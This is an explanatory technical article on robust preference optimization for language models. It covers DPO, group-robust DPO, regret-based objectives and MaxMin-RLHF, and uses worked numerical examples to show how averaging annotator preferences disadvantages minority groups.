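# Worst-group and distributionally robust objectives in preference optimization

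## Learning from pairwise comparisons, and what averaging does to a minority

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that uses people's judgements of the model's answers. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training adjusts the model to favour the kind of response they picked. Most procedures minimize the average loss over all these judgements. Worst-group objectives instead minimize the largest loss for any group of annotators, and distributionally robust objectives minimize the largest loss that could arise if the data had been somewhat different.

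Annotators disagree with one another, the people who use a model are seldom the people who labelled its training data, and some labels are mistakes. Researchers call a method "robust" if it addresses any one of these problems. Some of these methods give less weight to judgements that fit badly, rather than optimizing for a worst case.

### From comparisons to a loss

A comparison is one such judgement together with its subject: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. Fitting a model to comparisons takes an assumption about how the labels arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It attaches a number to each response, the reward r, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

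P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward counts. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1.39 gives 80%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. All annotators share one reward function, so a disagreement between two people enters the model as chance, exactly as if one person had wavered.

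The older way of using these rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before replacing it. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The policy is the model being trained, and the reference policy is the fixed model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

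Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

(reference probability of y) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

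where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and Z(x) a sum over every possible response. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley-Terry model needs. What remains is the margin,

m = β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))],

with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The margin measures how strongly the policy, relative to the reference policy, favours the response that the annotator preferred. Papers differ on whether it includes β. With β inside, as Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, define it, the DPO loss on one comparison is simply

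−log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A margin of 3 lowers the loss to 0.05. If the policy instead shifts strongly toward the rejected response and the margin reaches −3, the loss rises to 3.05, and it grows almost in proportion to the size of the margin as the margin becomes more negative.

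In the DPO gradient, each comparison is weighted by σ(−m), apart from the factor β, where m is the margin. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, and 0.95 at a margin of −3. Ordinary DPO therefore already gives more weight to comparisons it fits badly, though the weight never exceeds 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. Much of the work on robust objectives amounts to changing this weight, either raising or lowering it for badly fitted comparisons.

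### Eighty per cent against twenty

The effect of averaging can be calculated exactly for a single prompt with two responses, A and B, where 80% of annotators always prefer A, 20% always prefer B, and no label is wrong. The prompt doesn't indicate who is asking, so the policy has to use the same margin m in favour of A for everyone. The margin of the preferred response over the other is therefore m in a majority comparison and −m in a minority comparison.

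Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the DPO loss for a fixed pair of responses as a mixture of the loss under one label and the loss under the other, each multiplied by its probability. Here that gives

L(m) = 0.8 log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.2 log(1 + exp(m)).

The derivative of L is σ(m) − 0.8. It is zero when σ(m) = 0.8, so m = log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

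| Margin in favour of A | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 (average DPO) | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.65 |

Training moves the policy from the first row to the second. The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50, but the minority's loss more than doubles and ends about seven times as high as the majority's. Each minority comparison then has a gradient weight of 0.8, and each majority comparison has a weight of 0.2. Because there are four majority comparisons for every minority one, the two groups' gradients cancel and training stops.

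Accuracy is a cruder measure because it counts a comparison as correctly ordered whenever the margin has the right sign, whatever its size. Any positive m therefore gives 100% accuracy on the majority and 0% on the minority. Overall accuracy is then 80%, while worst-group accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons ordered correctly in the group where that share is lowest, is zero. *DARC*, a 2026 paper on generating text under annotator disagreement, cites several studies in which average scores hid lasting failures for sub-populations.

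The margin also understates the effect on the text users see. The odds of the policy producing A over B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(m/β). If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, a margin of log 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, so the policy still produces the minority's answer one time in five. If β is 0.1, the odds are 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one. So a policy can match the 80/20 split of the labels exactly under the Bradley-Terry model and still almost never give the answer that a fifth of the annotators preferred.

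Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, open with the same situation, in which one group prefers the first response and a smaller group prefers the second, and argue that averaging mostly serves the larger group. They propose training on the loss of the worst-off group instead. They also add a description or index of the group to the prompt, which the 80/20 example does not. A policy with that information can learn a separate margin for each group, so the two groups no longer have to share one. A small group may still do badly under averaging, because it supplied less data or because its preferences are harder to learn, but a better-trained policy could solve those problems. More training can't help in the 80/20 example, because any change that lowers one group's loss raises the other's.

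### Replacing the average with a worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the general framework behind the worst-case objectives. Ordinary training minimizes the expected loss on the observed data. DRO minimizes the largest expected loss over a whole set of data distributions:

min over π, max over Q in U(ρ), of E_Q[log(1 + exp(−m))].

The formula is usually read as a game. The developer picks a policy π, and an imagined adversary then picks the distribution Q on which that policy does worst. The adversary must choose Q from the uncertainty set U(ρ), which contains the distributions within radius ρ of the observed data. When ρ is zero, the set contains only the observed distribution, so the objective is the ordinary average.

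The adversary controls different things in different methods. In group DRO, it sets the group weights α, which are non-negative and sum to one, and the objective is the weighted sum of the groups' losses. If the adversary can choose any such weights, it puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Jian and Yang point out that the data within each group do not change.

When nobody has recorded the groups, the adversary can instead reweight individual comparisons within the radius. This covers many more possible changes in the data, but Kim and colleagues object that such an adversary may put much of the weight on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur, so that the policy gives up progress on ordinary data to guard against them. They keep the prompts and responses fixed and let the adversary change only the probability that a label goes one way. They argue that developers control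 how prompts and responses are produced and that more data reduces the uncertainty there, while uncertainty about what people prefer persists however much data one collects.

In the 80/20 example these adversaries all do the same thing, because with one prompt and two responses they can change only the share of comparisons that favour A. Jian and Yang measure changes in group weights by total variation distance, and under that measure a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary turn 80/20 into 70/30. The loss at m = 1.39 then rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and the margin that minimises the loss becomes smaller. On real data the adversaries differ, because reweighting a group increases the weight of all its comparisons together, including the easy ones, whereas reweighting single comparisons increases the weight of those the policy fits badly, whoever supplied them.

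### One word for several aims

"Robust" has no settled meaning in the literature. Jian and Yang classify the shifts a method might guard against by where they occur: in the mix of groups, in the prompts, or in the preferences expressed about a given pair of responses. The preference level includes both noisy feedback and real differences of taste within a group. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, likewise uses one uncertainty set for preferences that are noisy, vary between people, or change after deployment. Kim and colleagues list human subjectivity as a source of noise, along with errors by automated judges and people who answer differently on different days. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), which works with rankings of several responses, concentrates on unreliable labels, listing inconsistent annotators, near-ties and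 reward model errors as sources.

Treating these cases alike is mathematically convenient, since a single uncertainty set can contain all of them, but they can call for opposite changes to the weight of the same comparison. In the example, once average DPO has settled at m = 1.39, a comparison that records a preference for B over A has a loss of 1.61. If it came from a member of a stable minority, protecting that minority means giving the comparison more weight. But if it is a label flip, meaning the two responses were swapped when it was recorded, it should get less weight or none. If every such record is a flip, all the annotators prefer A, and the right margin is larger than 1.39. A developer who expects the model's future users to be evenly split between A and B would also give the comparison more weight, for a reason unrelated to fairness.

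If each annotator labels the pair only once, all of these cases produce the same data set, with 80% of the labels favouring A and 20% favouring B. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a minority preference from a labelling error, and a method that relies on the loss alone implicitly treats the 20% as one or the other, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

### Similar names for different methods

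The abbreviation GRPO refers to two different methods. Ramesh and colleagues use it for Group Robust Preference Optimization. A few months earlier, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had used it for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which became a standard tool of reinforcement learning for language models. In that method, a group is a batch of answers the model generates to one question (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), not a group of people, and training does not optimize for the worst-off group. A reward model scores the answers, and training reinforces each one according to how far its score lies above the batch's mean, measured in standard deviations.

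Even some papers about the relative method get its name wrong. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) expands the letters as "Group Reward Proxy Optimization", and *Chart-RVR* (2025) expands them as "Group Relative Preference Optimization", which differs from the robust method's name by one word. Ramesh and colleagues use a clearer label, GR-DPO, for their robust objective when they build it on the DPO loss. Spelling this out as "group-robust DPO" avoids the confusion.

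A third method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), trains an additional module on the survey answers of several groups so that it can predict a new group's preferences from a few examples (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023). Developers can then steer a language model towards that group. The groups in the paper are real, consisting of 22 demographic groups in the United States and the populations of 14 countries. However, GPO serves whichever group the developer selects and is not designed to find a policy that is tolerable to all of them.

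Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) use both senses of "group" in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. They argue that scoring each answer against its own batch, as standard group relative policy optimization does, biases training towards the most common preferences. Their version scores an answer against the past rewards of users with similar preferences. On a film recommendation task with four candidates, it picked the right film 65.8% of the time, against 63.8% for the standard method. Those figures are averages over users, and the training objective is also an average, so the two-point gain does not show how the worst-served users fared.

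## Minimizing the loss of the worst-off group

Ramesh and colleagues apply group DRO directly to the DPO loss. They sort the comparisons into K groups, for instance by the annotator's country, and compute the average loss within each one. Where ordinary DPO counts a group in proportion to its size, group-robust DPO minimizes the largest group average:

min over π, max over g, of L_g(π), where L_g(π) is the mean of −log σ(m) over group g's comparisons.

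Group sizes do not appear in this formula. If 300 comparisons from one country have an average loss of 0.8 and 30,000 from another have an average loss of 0.7, the objective depends only on the 300 until the two averages are equal.

The maximum is awkward to train on. It supplies a gradient from one group at a time and jumps to a different gradient whenever another group becomes the worst. Ramesh and colleagues therefore use the equivalent form with group weights α:

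max over g of L_g(π) = max over α of Σ α_g L_g(π).

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst group has all the weight. With group losses of 0.22 and 1.61, weights of (0.5, 0.5) give 0.92, weights of (0.2, 0.8) give 1.33, and weights of (0, 1) give 1.61. Training can now shift the weights gradually instead of switching from one group to another.

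### One step of the algorithm

Each step updates the weights first and the policy second. N_g is the number of comparisons from group g, and N is the total.

1. Pick a group at random with probability N_g/N, and draw one comparison from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ = −log σ(m) on that comparison, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × ℓ × N/N_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
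4. Take a gradient step on ℓ, multiplied by the new weight α_g and by N/N_g. If the parameters leave their permitted range, move them back to its edge.

The factor N/N_g corrects for group size. With an 80/20 split, the algorithm draws comparisons from the majority four times as often as from the minority, but multiplies majority losses by 1.25 and minority losses by 5. On average, each group contributes α_g times its own gradient, regardless of how many comparisons it has.

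Each update multiplies the group weights, so past losses add up in the exponent. A group that had a high loss early in training therefore keeps a raised weight for some time after its loss falls.

Suppose the weights in the 80/20 example start at (0.5, 0.5), the step size is 1, and the policy is the one that average DPO produces, with a majority loss of 0.22 and a minority loss of 1.61. For simplicity, let each update use both groups' average losses instead of one sampled comparison. After one update, the majority's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.22) = 0.625 and the minority's becomes 0.5 × exp(1.61) = 2.5. Dividing by their sum gives (0.2, 0.8), the reverse of the proportions in the data. The two groups' gradients cancelled under averaging, but now the minority's weighted gradient lowers the margin with size 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while the majority's raises it with size 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the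 margin falls. A second update at the same losses would move the weights to about (0.06, 0.94).

Ramesh and colleagues omit the minus sign from the loss when describing the algorithm, writing it as log σ(m), and the error remains in the published version. Anyone implementing the method from the text would need to correct the sign. Taken literally, the formula would reverse the method. The weights in the example would move to (0.8, 0.2), and the gradient step would make preferred responses less likely. Their objective and convergence proof both use −log σ(m), which is clearly what they intended.

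### The 80/20 example with and without the group's name

With a single margin m for everyone, the larger of the two groups' losses is log(1 + exp(|m|)), which is smallest at m = 0. Both groups then have a loss of 0.69, and the average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.69. The untrained reference policy has the same losses, so the policy learns nothing from this pair. The result would be the same with a 99/1 split, or if one group were a single annotator who always disagreed.

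With a margin of zero, the trained policy also keeps the reference policy's odds between A and B, so the text users see is not a compromise. If the reference policy wrote A 99 times out of 100, the trained policy does too, and the minority gains only in that training has not made things worse for it.

Ramesh and colleagues avoid this deadlock by naming the group in the prompt. Their prompts for survey questions begin with "Opinion of people in" and the name of a country.

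| Training | Margin for A (majority, minority) | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average DPO, shared prompt | 1.39, 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Group-robust DPO, shared prompt | 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Either objective, group in prompt, stopped at a margin of 3 | 3, −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the policy can set a separate margin for each group, the groups no longer conflict, and most of the reason for weighting them disappears. Minimizing Σ α_g L_g then minimizes each L_g separately, so the same policy is best for any positive weights, and averaging the losses would also find it.

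The weights still matter when model capacity, data or training time is limited. The groups share most of the network's parameters, so a small model may fit one country better by fitting another worse. With little data, the weights affect which groups' comparisons shape the features that all groups rely on. If training stops early, the model will have learned more about the groups with higher weights. In their conference slides, Ramesh and colleagues make much the same distinction. They use the group information in the prompt to handle differences in preference, and the worst-case objective to handle uneven data.

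The drawback is that the deployed model must be told which group it is answering for. This training provides no guarantee for a user whose prompt names no group, and it does little for a user who disagrees with most people in their own country. Finding one policy for people who disagree but whose prompts look alike is a separate problem, which other researchers approach by maximizing the lowest reward.

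### Where the robustness enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward and then optimizes a policy, and a developer could make either step robust. Ramesh and colleagues study a policy step that maximizes the lowest penalized reward over groups instead of the average. They prove that the solution has the same form that DPO is built on, except that the reward depends on the group named in the prompt.

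The proof rewrites each group's objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the best policy for that group's prompts. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. Since every prompt includes its group, one policy can be best for all groups. That policy makes every divergence zero, so no choice of group weights can make another policy better.

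The conclusion drawn from this differs between the first version of the paper and the published one. In the first version, Proposition 2 states that inserting the solution into the ordinary, average reward loss gives the group-robust DPO loss. That cannot be right, because inserting the ordinary solution into the ordinary loss gives ordinary DPO. The published version uses the worst-group reward loss instead, and adds that making only the policy step robust brings no benefit. On the corrected reading, all the robustness of group-robust DPO comes from how it fits the reward.

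The result and its limits depend on the prompt identifying the group. If two groups with opposite preferences share a prompt, no policy is best for both, so the divergences cannot all be zero and a robust policy step does change the solution.

The proof also lets the policy take any form. With that much freedom and unlimited data, a robust reward-fitting step would make no difference either, because one solution minimizes every group's loss. So the proposition does not establish that robustness helps in one step and not in the other. Any advantage has to come from limits on the model or the data, which the proof leaves out.

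### Convergence, and a version with squared loss

Ramesh and colleagues show that the algorithm approaches the best achievable worst-group loss at a rate of T^(−1/2), where T is the number of steps. Halving the remaining error therefore takes four times as many steps. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, convex in the parameters, and limited in how fast it can change, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex set. DPO meets these conditions when developers train only the last layer and the reference policy is uniform, but not when they train the whole network, as Ramesh and colleagues do in their language model experiment.

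The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, but the algorithm as written returns those from the last step. This can matter because the group weights tend to overshoot. In the 80/20 example with a shared prompt, weights of (0.06, 0.94) push the margin toward −2.75. Once the margin passes zero, the majority becomes the worse-off group and the weights start to swing back. The average over many such swings can be close to the optimum even when individual steps are not.

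The guarantee is weaker when one group is small, because the error bound grows with the square root of the ratio of N to the smallest group's size. For an 80/20 split, that ratio is 5. Ramesh and colleagues also analyse a variant that samples all groups equally often, which replaces the ratio with the number of groups, here 2. This gives a better bound whenever group sizes differ, but they chose proportional sampling because they found it the most numerically stable.

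They also build a version on a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues developed to stop DPO from overfitting. Most data sets contain one label per pair, so every preference looks certain, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. IPO gives the margin a target instead. With β included in the margin, its loss is

(m − 1/2)² / β²,

so overshooting the target costs as much as falling short by the same amount. Group-robust IPO, or GR-IPO, minimizes the largest group average of this loss. When only the last layer is trainable, the best parameters for given weights have an exact formula, that of a weighted linear regression. The algorithm can then compute every group's loss, update all the weights together as in the worked example, and solve the regression again.

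Replacing the DPO loss with the IPO loss does not help with the shared-prompt conflict. In the 80/20 example, average IPO settles at a margin of 0.3, while GR-IPO settles at zero, as group-robust DPO does.

### Experiments with two artificial groups

Ramesh and colleagues first test the method on simulated data with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons. Each reward is a weighted sum of four features of the situation and the response. They compare the robust methods with plain DPO and IPO, and with importance weighting, which divides each comparison's loss by the size of its group and keeps these weights fixed. They average the results over 20 random seeds and measure the worst group's validation loss and reward error, which is the true reward the group loses when the policy picks the response it ranks highest.

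The three scenarios separate two sources of disadvantage:

- The groups differ in size, 20% against 80%, but their comparisons are equally hard.
- The groups are equal in size, but one compares the most dissimilar responses and the other the most similar ones, which are harder to tell apart.
- The groups differ in both respects.

The robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss and reward error in all three scenarios. When the groups differed only in size, importance weighting came close to them because it corrects for group size. When the groups differed only in difficulty, importance weighting was identical to plain training. The robust methods led most clearly when both differed. Ramesh and colleagues plot these results without printing the values. In the last scenario, the axis for the worst group's DPO loss has marks at 0.5 and 0.6, while a policy that has learned nothing has a loss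 of 0.69.

The two groups in this main set-up have the same preferences. Multiplying out the feature and reward definitions gives both groups the same reward for every response in every situation. The features appear in a different order for each group, and the policy cannot fit both orders at once because it has one set of parameters for both groups. The experiment is therefore a clean test of competition over shared parameters, but it provides little evidence about conflicting preferences.

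An experiment in the appendix comes closer to real conflict between groups. Both groups have the same features but different rewards, so the policy cannot tell them apart and has to serve both. Group-robust DPO again had the lowest worst-group reward error when the groups differed in difficulty. GR-IPO lowered the worst group's validation loss, but its reward error was higher than that of plain IPO. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Since the loss that improved was a validation loss, another possible explanation is that the squared loss is a poor guide to the reward a group receives.

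### Five countries and a language model

The second experiment uses Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions that records the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. Ramesh and colleagues use data from five countries, with 572 items from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. They use 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing. For every question, the country's most popular option is the preferred response and another option, chosen at random, is the rejected one. They first fine-tune the model on the popular answers, then train it further with either IPO or GR-IPO, and average the results over five seeds.

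GR-IPO had the lower worst-group loss and the higher worst-group accuracy on the test data, and the losses of the five countries were closer together. These results too are plotted without printed values, but the accuracy axis has marks at 70% and 75%, so the improvement is probably a few percentage points. The loss axis runs from about 1,600 to 2,000. With β at 0.01, every comparison starts this stage of training with a loss of 2,500, so both methods remained far from the target margin for the worst-off country.

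A difference of a few points is small for test sets of this size. Ten per cent of the data is about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan, so one question changes a country's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points. Averaging over seeds evens out differences between training runs, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few questions.

As intended, the weights rose for groups 2 and 5, on which the model initially performed worst, and fell for the other three. No weight came close to 1, perhaps because the step size was tiny. At the initial loss, drawing one comparison from a group of average size raised that group's weight by about half a per cent. If the numbering follows the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so the weights would have reflected difficulty rather than a shortage of examples.

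Three features of the design limit what follows from the result:

- There was no importance-weighted version of IPO in this experiment, so it does not show that adaptive weights do better than fixed ones.
- The learning-rate schedule followed the worst group's validation loss for GR-IPO and the average loss for IPO, and some of the gain may come from that.
- The labels keep only each country's most popular answer. If 51% of respondents chose one option, training treats it exactly like an option that 95% chose, and disagreement within a country disappears.

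Ramesh and colleagues expect their method to have no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. They also note that minimax methods often improve performance on the worst group at the expense of average or best-group performance, and they offer a parameter to control this trade-off.

### A group whose loss cannot fall

The objective also has a weakness that the survey labels hide. A group's loss can be high because the policy serves it badly or because the group's own answers are inconsistent, and the weights change in the same way in both cases.

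Suppose two groups have separate prompts, so they do not conflict. Members of one group always prefer A, while members of the other split 60/40 on each pair. The lowest loss any policy can reach on the divided group is 0.67, at a margin of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, because the remaining loss comes from disagreement that the prompt does not explain. The consistent group's loss starts at 0.69 and could fall close to zero.

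The worst-group loss cannot go below 0.67. The consistent group reaches that level at a margin of just 0.04, where the policy gives A a 51% chance of winning the comparison. Anything more the policy learns about this group does not change the objective.

In practice the algorithm would continue past that point for a while, because the consistent group starts with half the weight. But as its loss falls, so does its weight. Once its loss is 0.05, each full update with a step size of 1 multiplies the ratio of its weight to the divided group's by about 0.54. Ten updates shrink the ratio by a factor of about 500. From then on, the divided group holds nearly all the weight, even though its loss can't fall any further.

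The problem can arise even when annotators are careful. If a country's regions disagree, its minimum loss is high when the developer treats the country as one group, and much lower when the developer splits it by region. So how developers define the groups partly determines whose preferences get more weight. If no pair appears twice, a large model can also memorize inconsistent labels. The group's training loss then falls, but only because the policy has learned noise.

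Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe the same failure in general supervised learning. As a remedy, they propose minimizing the largest regret across distributions, where regret is a model's loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss that any available model could reach on it. Their example is estimating an average with squared loss. One data source always produces 0.1, the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only permitted estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

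| Estimate | Loss on constant source | Loss on random source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a better estimate for the two sources together than 0.6. Minimizing the largest loss nevertheless selects 0.6. Compared with 0.3, this reduces the loss on the random source, most of which is unavoidable, by 0.03 and increases the loss on the other source by 0.21.

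For the two groups of annotators, subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would leave the divided group with a starting regret of 0.02 and the consistent group with 0.69. Training would then concentrate on the consistent group, which can still improve. Subtraction would not resolve the 80/20 conflict, because each side could reach a loss of almost zero with its own policy. There is almost nothing to subtract, so the best shared margin is still zero.

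Minimizing the largest regret can also fail, as Agarwal and Zhang show with a second example. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has losses of slightly over 0.5 and 0.4. Most people would choose the second. But if some third model reaches zero loss on the first distribution, the largest regrets are 0.5 for the first model and slightly over 0.5 for the second. The rule therefore selects the first model, giving up a large improvement on one distribution to avoid a negligible increase in loss on the other.

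A developer would also have to estimate each group's minimum loss, and the most obvious way is to train a separate policy for each group. If each pair has only one label, the estimate would have to come from held-out data, because a flexible policy can push any group's training loss towards zero. The estimates would be least reliable for small groups, which are often the groups the method is meant to help.

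Two later papers on supervised learning address the same problem. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) also subtracts each subgroup's unavoidable loss, and aims to cover subgroups beyond those in the training data. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) instead measures how far a model's predictions are from the true underlying function, which avoids rewarding or punishing a group for its noise level. The latter paper also describes the regret method as a simple modification of the standard group DRO algorithm, so applying that method to preference data should not be difficult in principle.

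*FairPO* (2025) extends group-robust DPO to multi-label classification. Jian and Yang also extend it, combining its group weights with protection against shifts in prompts and labels. Their protection against label shifts adds a penalty to a group's loss but does not subtract the part of that loss that no policy could remove.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, apply worst-case weights to reasoning tasks instead of groups of people, using the unrelated Group Relative Policy Optimization. When they optimized strictly for the worst task, nearly all the weight went to one task at a time, jumping to another when that one fell behind, and the model almost stopped training on a number puzzle called Countdown. They then based the weights on each task's recent improvement as well as its reward, and added a sampling method that matches each task's share of useful examples to its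 weight. Together, these changes raised worst-task accuracy by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard training, with competitive average accuracy. The weighting rule doesn't solve the problem of irreducible loss, because it gives more weight to tasks that have stopped improving, including those that have reached their limit.

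## One policy for groups that disagree: maximizing the lowest reward

When people want different answers to similar prompts, one policy has to serve them all, and the developer must decide which group counts as worst off. Group-robust DPO uses loss to identify that group, where loss measures how badly the policy's margins predict a group's choices. Two other measures, reward and regret, are based on the responses the policy writes. A group's reward is the average value its members place on those responses. Its regret is how far that reward falls short of what a policy made for the group alone would achieve.

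### Three responses and two groups

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The majority likes A best, the minority likes B best, and C is a compromise.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Minority (20%) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

We set the KL penalty to zero to keep the arithmetic simple, so the policy can mix the responses in any proportions. The average reward is 0.8 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.54 for C, so the policy that maximizes the average always answers A.

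The policy that maximizes the lowest reward mixes B and C. If a policy gives C with probability c and B otherwise, the majority receives 0.6c and the minority 0.4 − 0.1c. These rewards are equal at c = 4/7, where each group gets 0.34.

Minimizing the largest regret gives a mixture of A and C. The highest possible reward is 1 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority, so if the policy gives C with probability c, their regrets are 0.4c and 0.4 − 0.3c. These are also equal at c = 4/7, where each group gets about 0.23 less than its highest possible reward.

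| Objective | Policy | Majority reward (regret) | Minority reward (regret) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | A | 1 (0) | 0 (0.40) | 0.80 |
| Highest minimum reward | 3/7 B, 4/7 C | 0.34 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.06) | 0.34 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 3/7 A, 4/7 C | 0.77 (0.23) | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.65 |

Always answering C would give the majority a reward of 0.6 and the minority 0.3. The max-min mixture imposes a severe loss on the majority for a small gain to the minority: it lowers the majority's reward by 0.26 and raises the minority's by 0.04 by sometimes giving the response that the majority values at zero.

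Ranking the groups by loss can give yet another answer, because part of each group's loss is irreducible. Under the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards, if every pair came up equally often, a perfect fit would still leave an average loss of 0.68 on the minority's comparisons and 0.64 on the majority's. By that measure, the minority would be worst off even if it always received B and had no regret.

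### MaxMin-RLHF and its impossibility theorem

The best-known method of this kind comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. It fits a separate reward r_u for each group u and then trains one policy on

max over π, min over u, of E[r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it does not affect which group ranks lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from egalitarian social choice theory, which holds that a society should maximize the utility of its worst-off members.

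Their case against a single reward model rests on a theorem about what a group loses when its comparisons, a share η of the data, are pooled with everyone else's. The theorem concerns the alignment gap, which is the penalized reward a group would get from its own best policy minus what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward. It puts this gap at no less than

λ / (64 β² L) × ε(1 − η) / D².

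Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preference probabilities. D limits the size of the features from which the model computes rewards, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and 1/L is a lower limit on the probability of any response. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. It also rises as β falls, because the policy then follows the mistaken reward more closely.

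The proof contains mistakes that make the bound look stronger than it is. The alignment gap depends on the square of the reward error, but the last line doesn't square ε(1 − η) or L. In the earlier 80/20 example, where ε is close to 1, squaring corrects the factor from 0.8 to 0.64 for the minority and from 0.2 to 0.04 for the majority. The proof also omits the normalizing sum Z(x), so a uniform shift in rewards counts as misalignment even though it doesn't change the policy.

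Even without these errors, the bound would be of little use for estimating the size of the gap. It shrinks with the probability of the least likely response, which is practically zero because a language model can write so many different responses.

The qualitative conclusion follows without that formal argument, because one policy cannot be the best for two groups whose best policies differ. This applies to every shared policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces. The alignment gap is also a form of regret, whereas MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the lowest reward. In the three-response example, MaxMin-RLHF leaves the majority with a regret of 0.66, which is more than the minority's regret when the policy always answers A.

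### Finding the groups

Most data sets do not record which group an annotator belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues infer it with a version of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices taken together.
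2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

The method depends on having several comparisons from each person. Suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 60%, and the other gives each 40%. After ten comparisons the evidence favours the first model by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. After one comparison the odds are only 1.5 to 1. (Repeated choices also help to separate dissent from error.)

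Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, replace the all-or-nothing assignment with a weighted one. An annotator with 58 to 1 odds of belonging to one group would count 98% towards that group and 2% towards the other. The method trains a separate DPO policy for each group, without reward models.

They also prove that one comparison per person may not be enough to find the groups, however many people take part. If half the population has some reward function and the other half has the opposite one, people split 50/50 on every pair of responses, just as they would if everyone were indifferent between all responses.

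Asking each person to choose among three responses solves this problem if rewards are linear in known features and the responses vary enough. Suppose half the annotators assign rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to three responses, and the other half assign −2, 0 and 2. Together they choose the first and third responses 44% of the time each and the second 12% of the time, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each response a third of the time.

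### Training the policy

Once the reward models are ready, MaxMin-RLHF repeatedly estimates each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy by reinforcement learning on only the reward of the group with the lowest average. That group may change from one round to the next.

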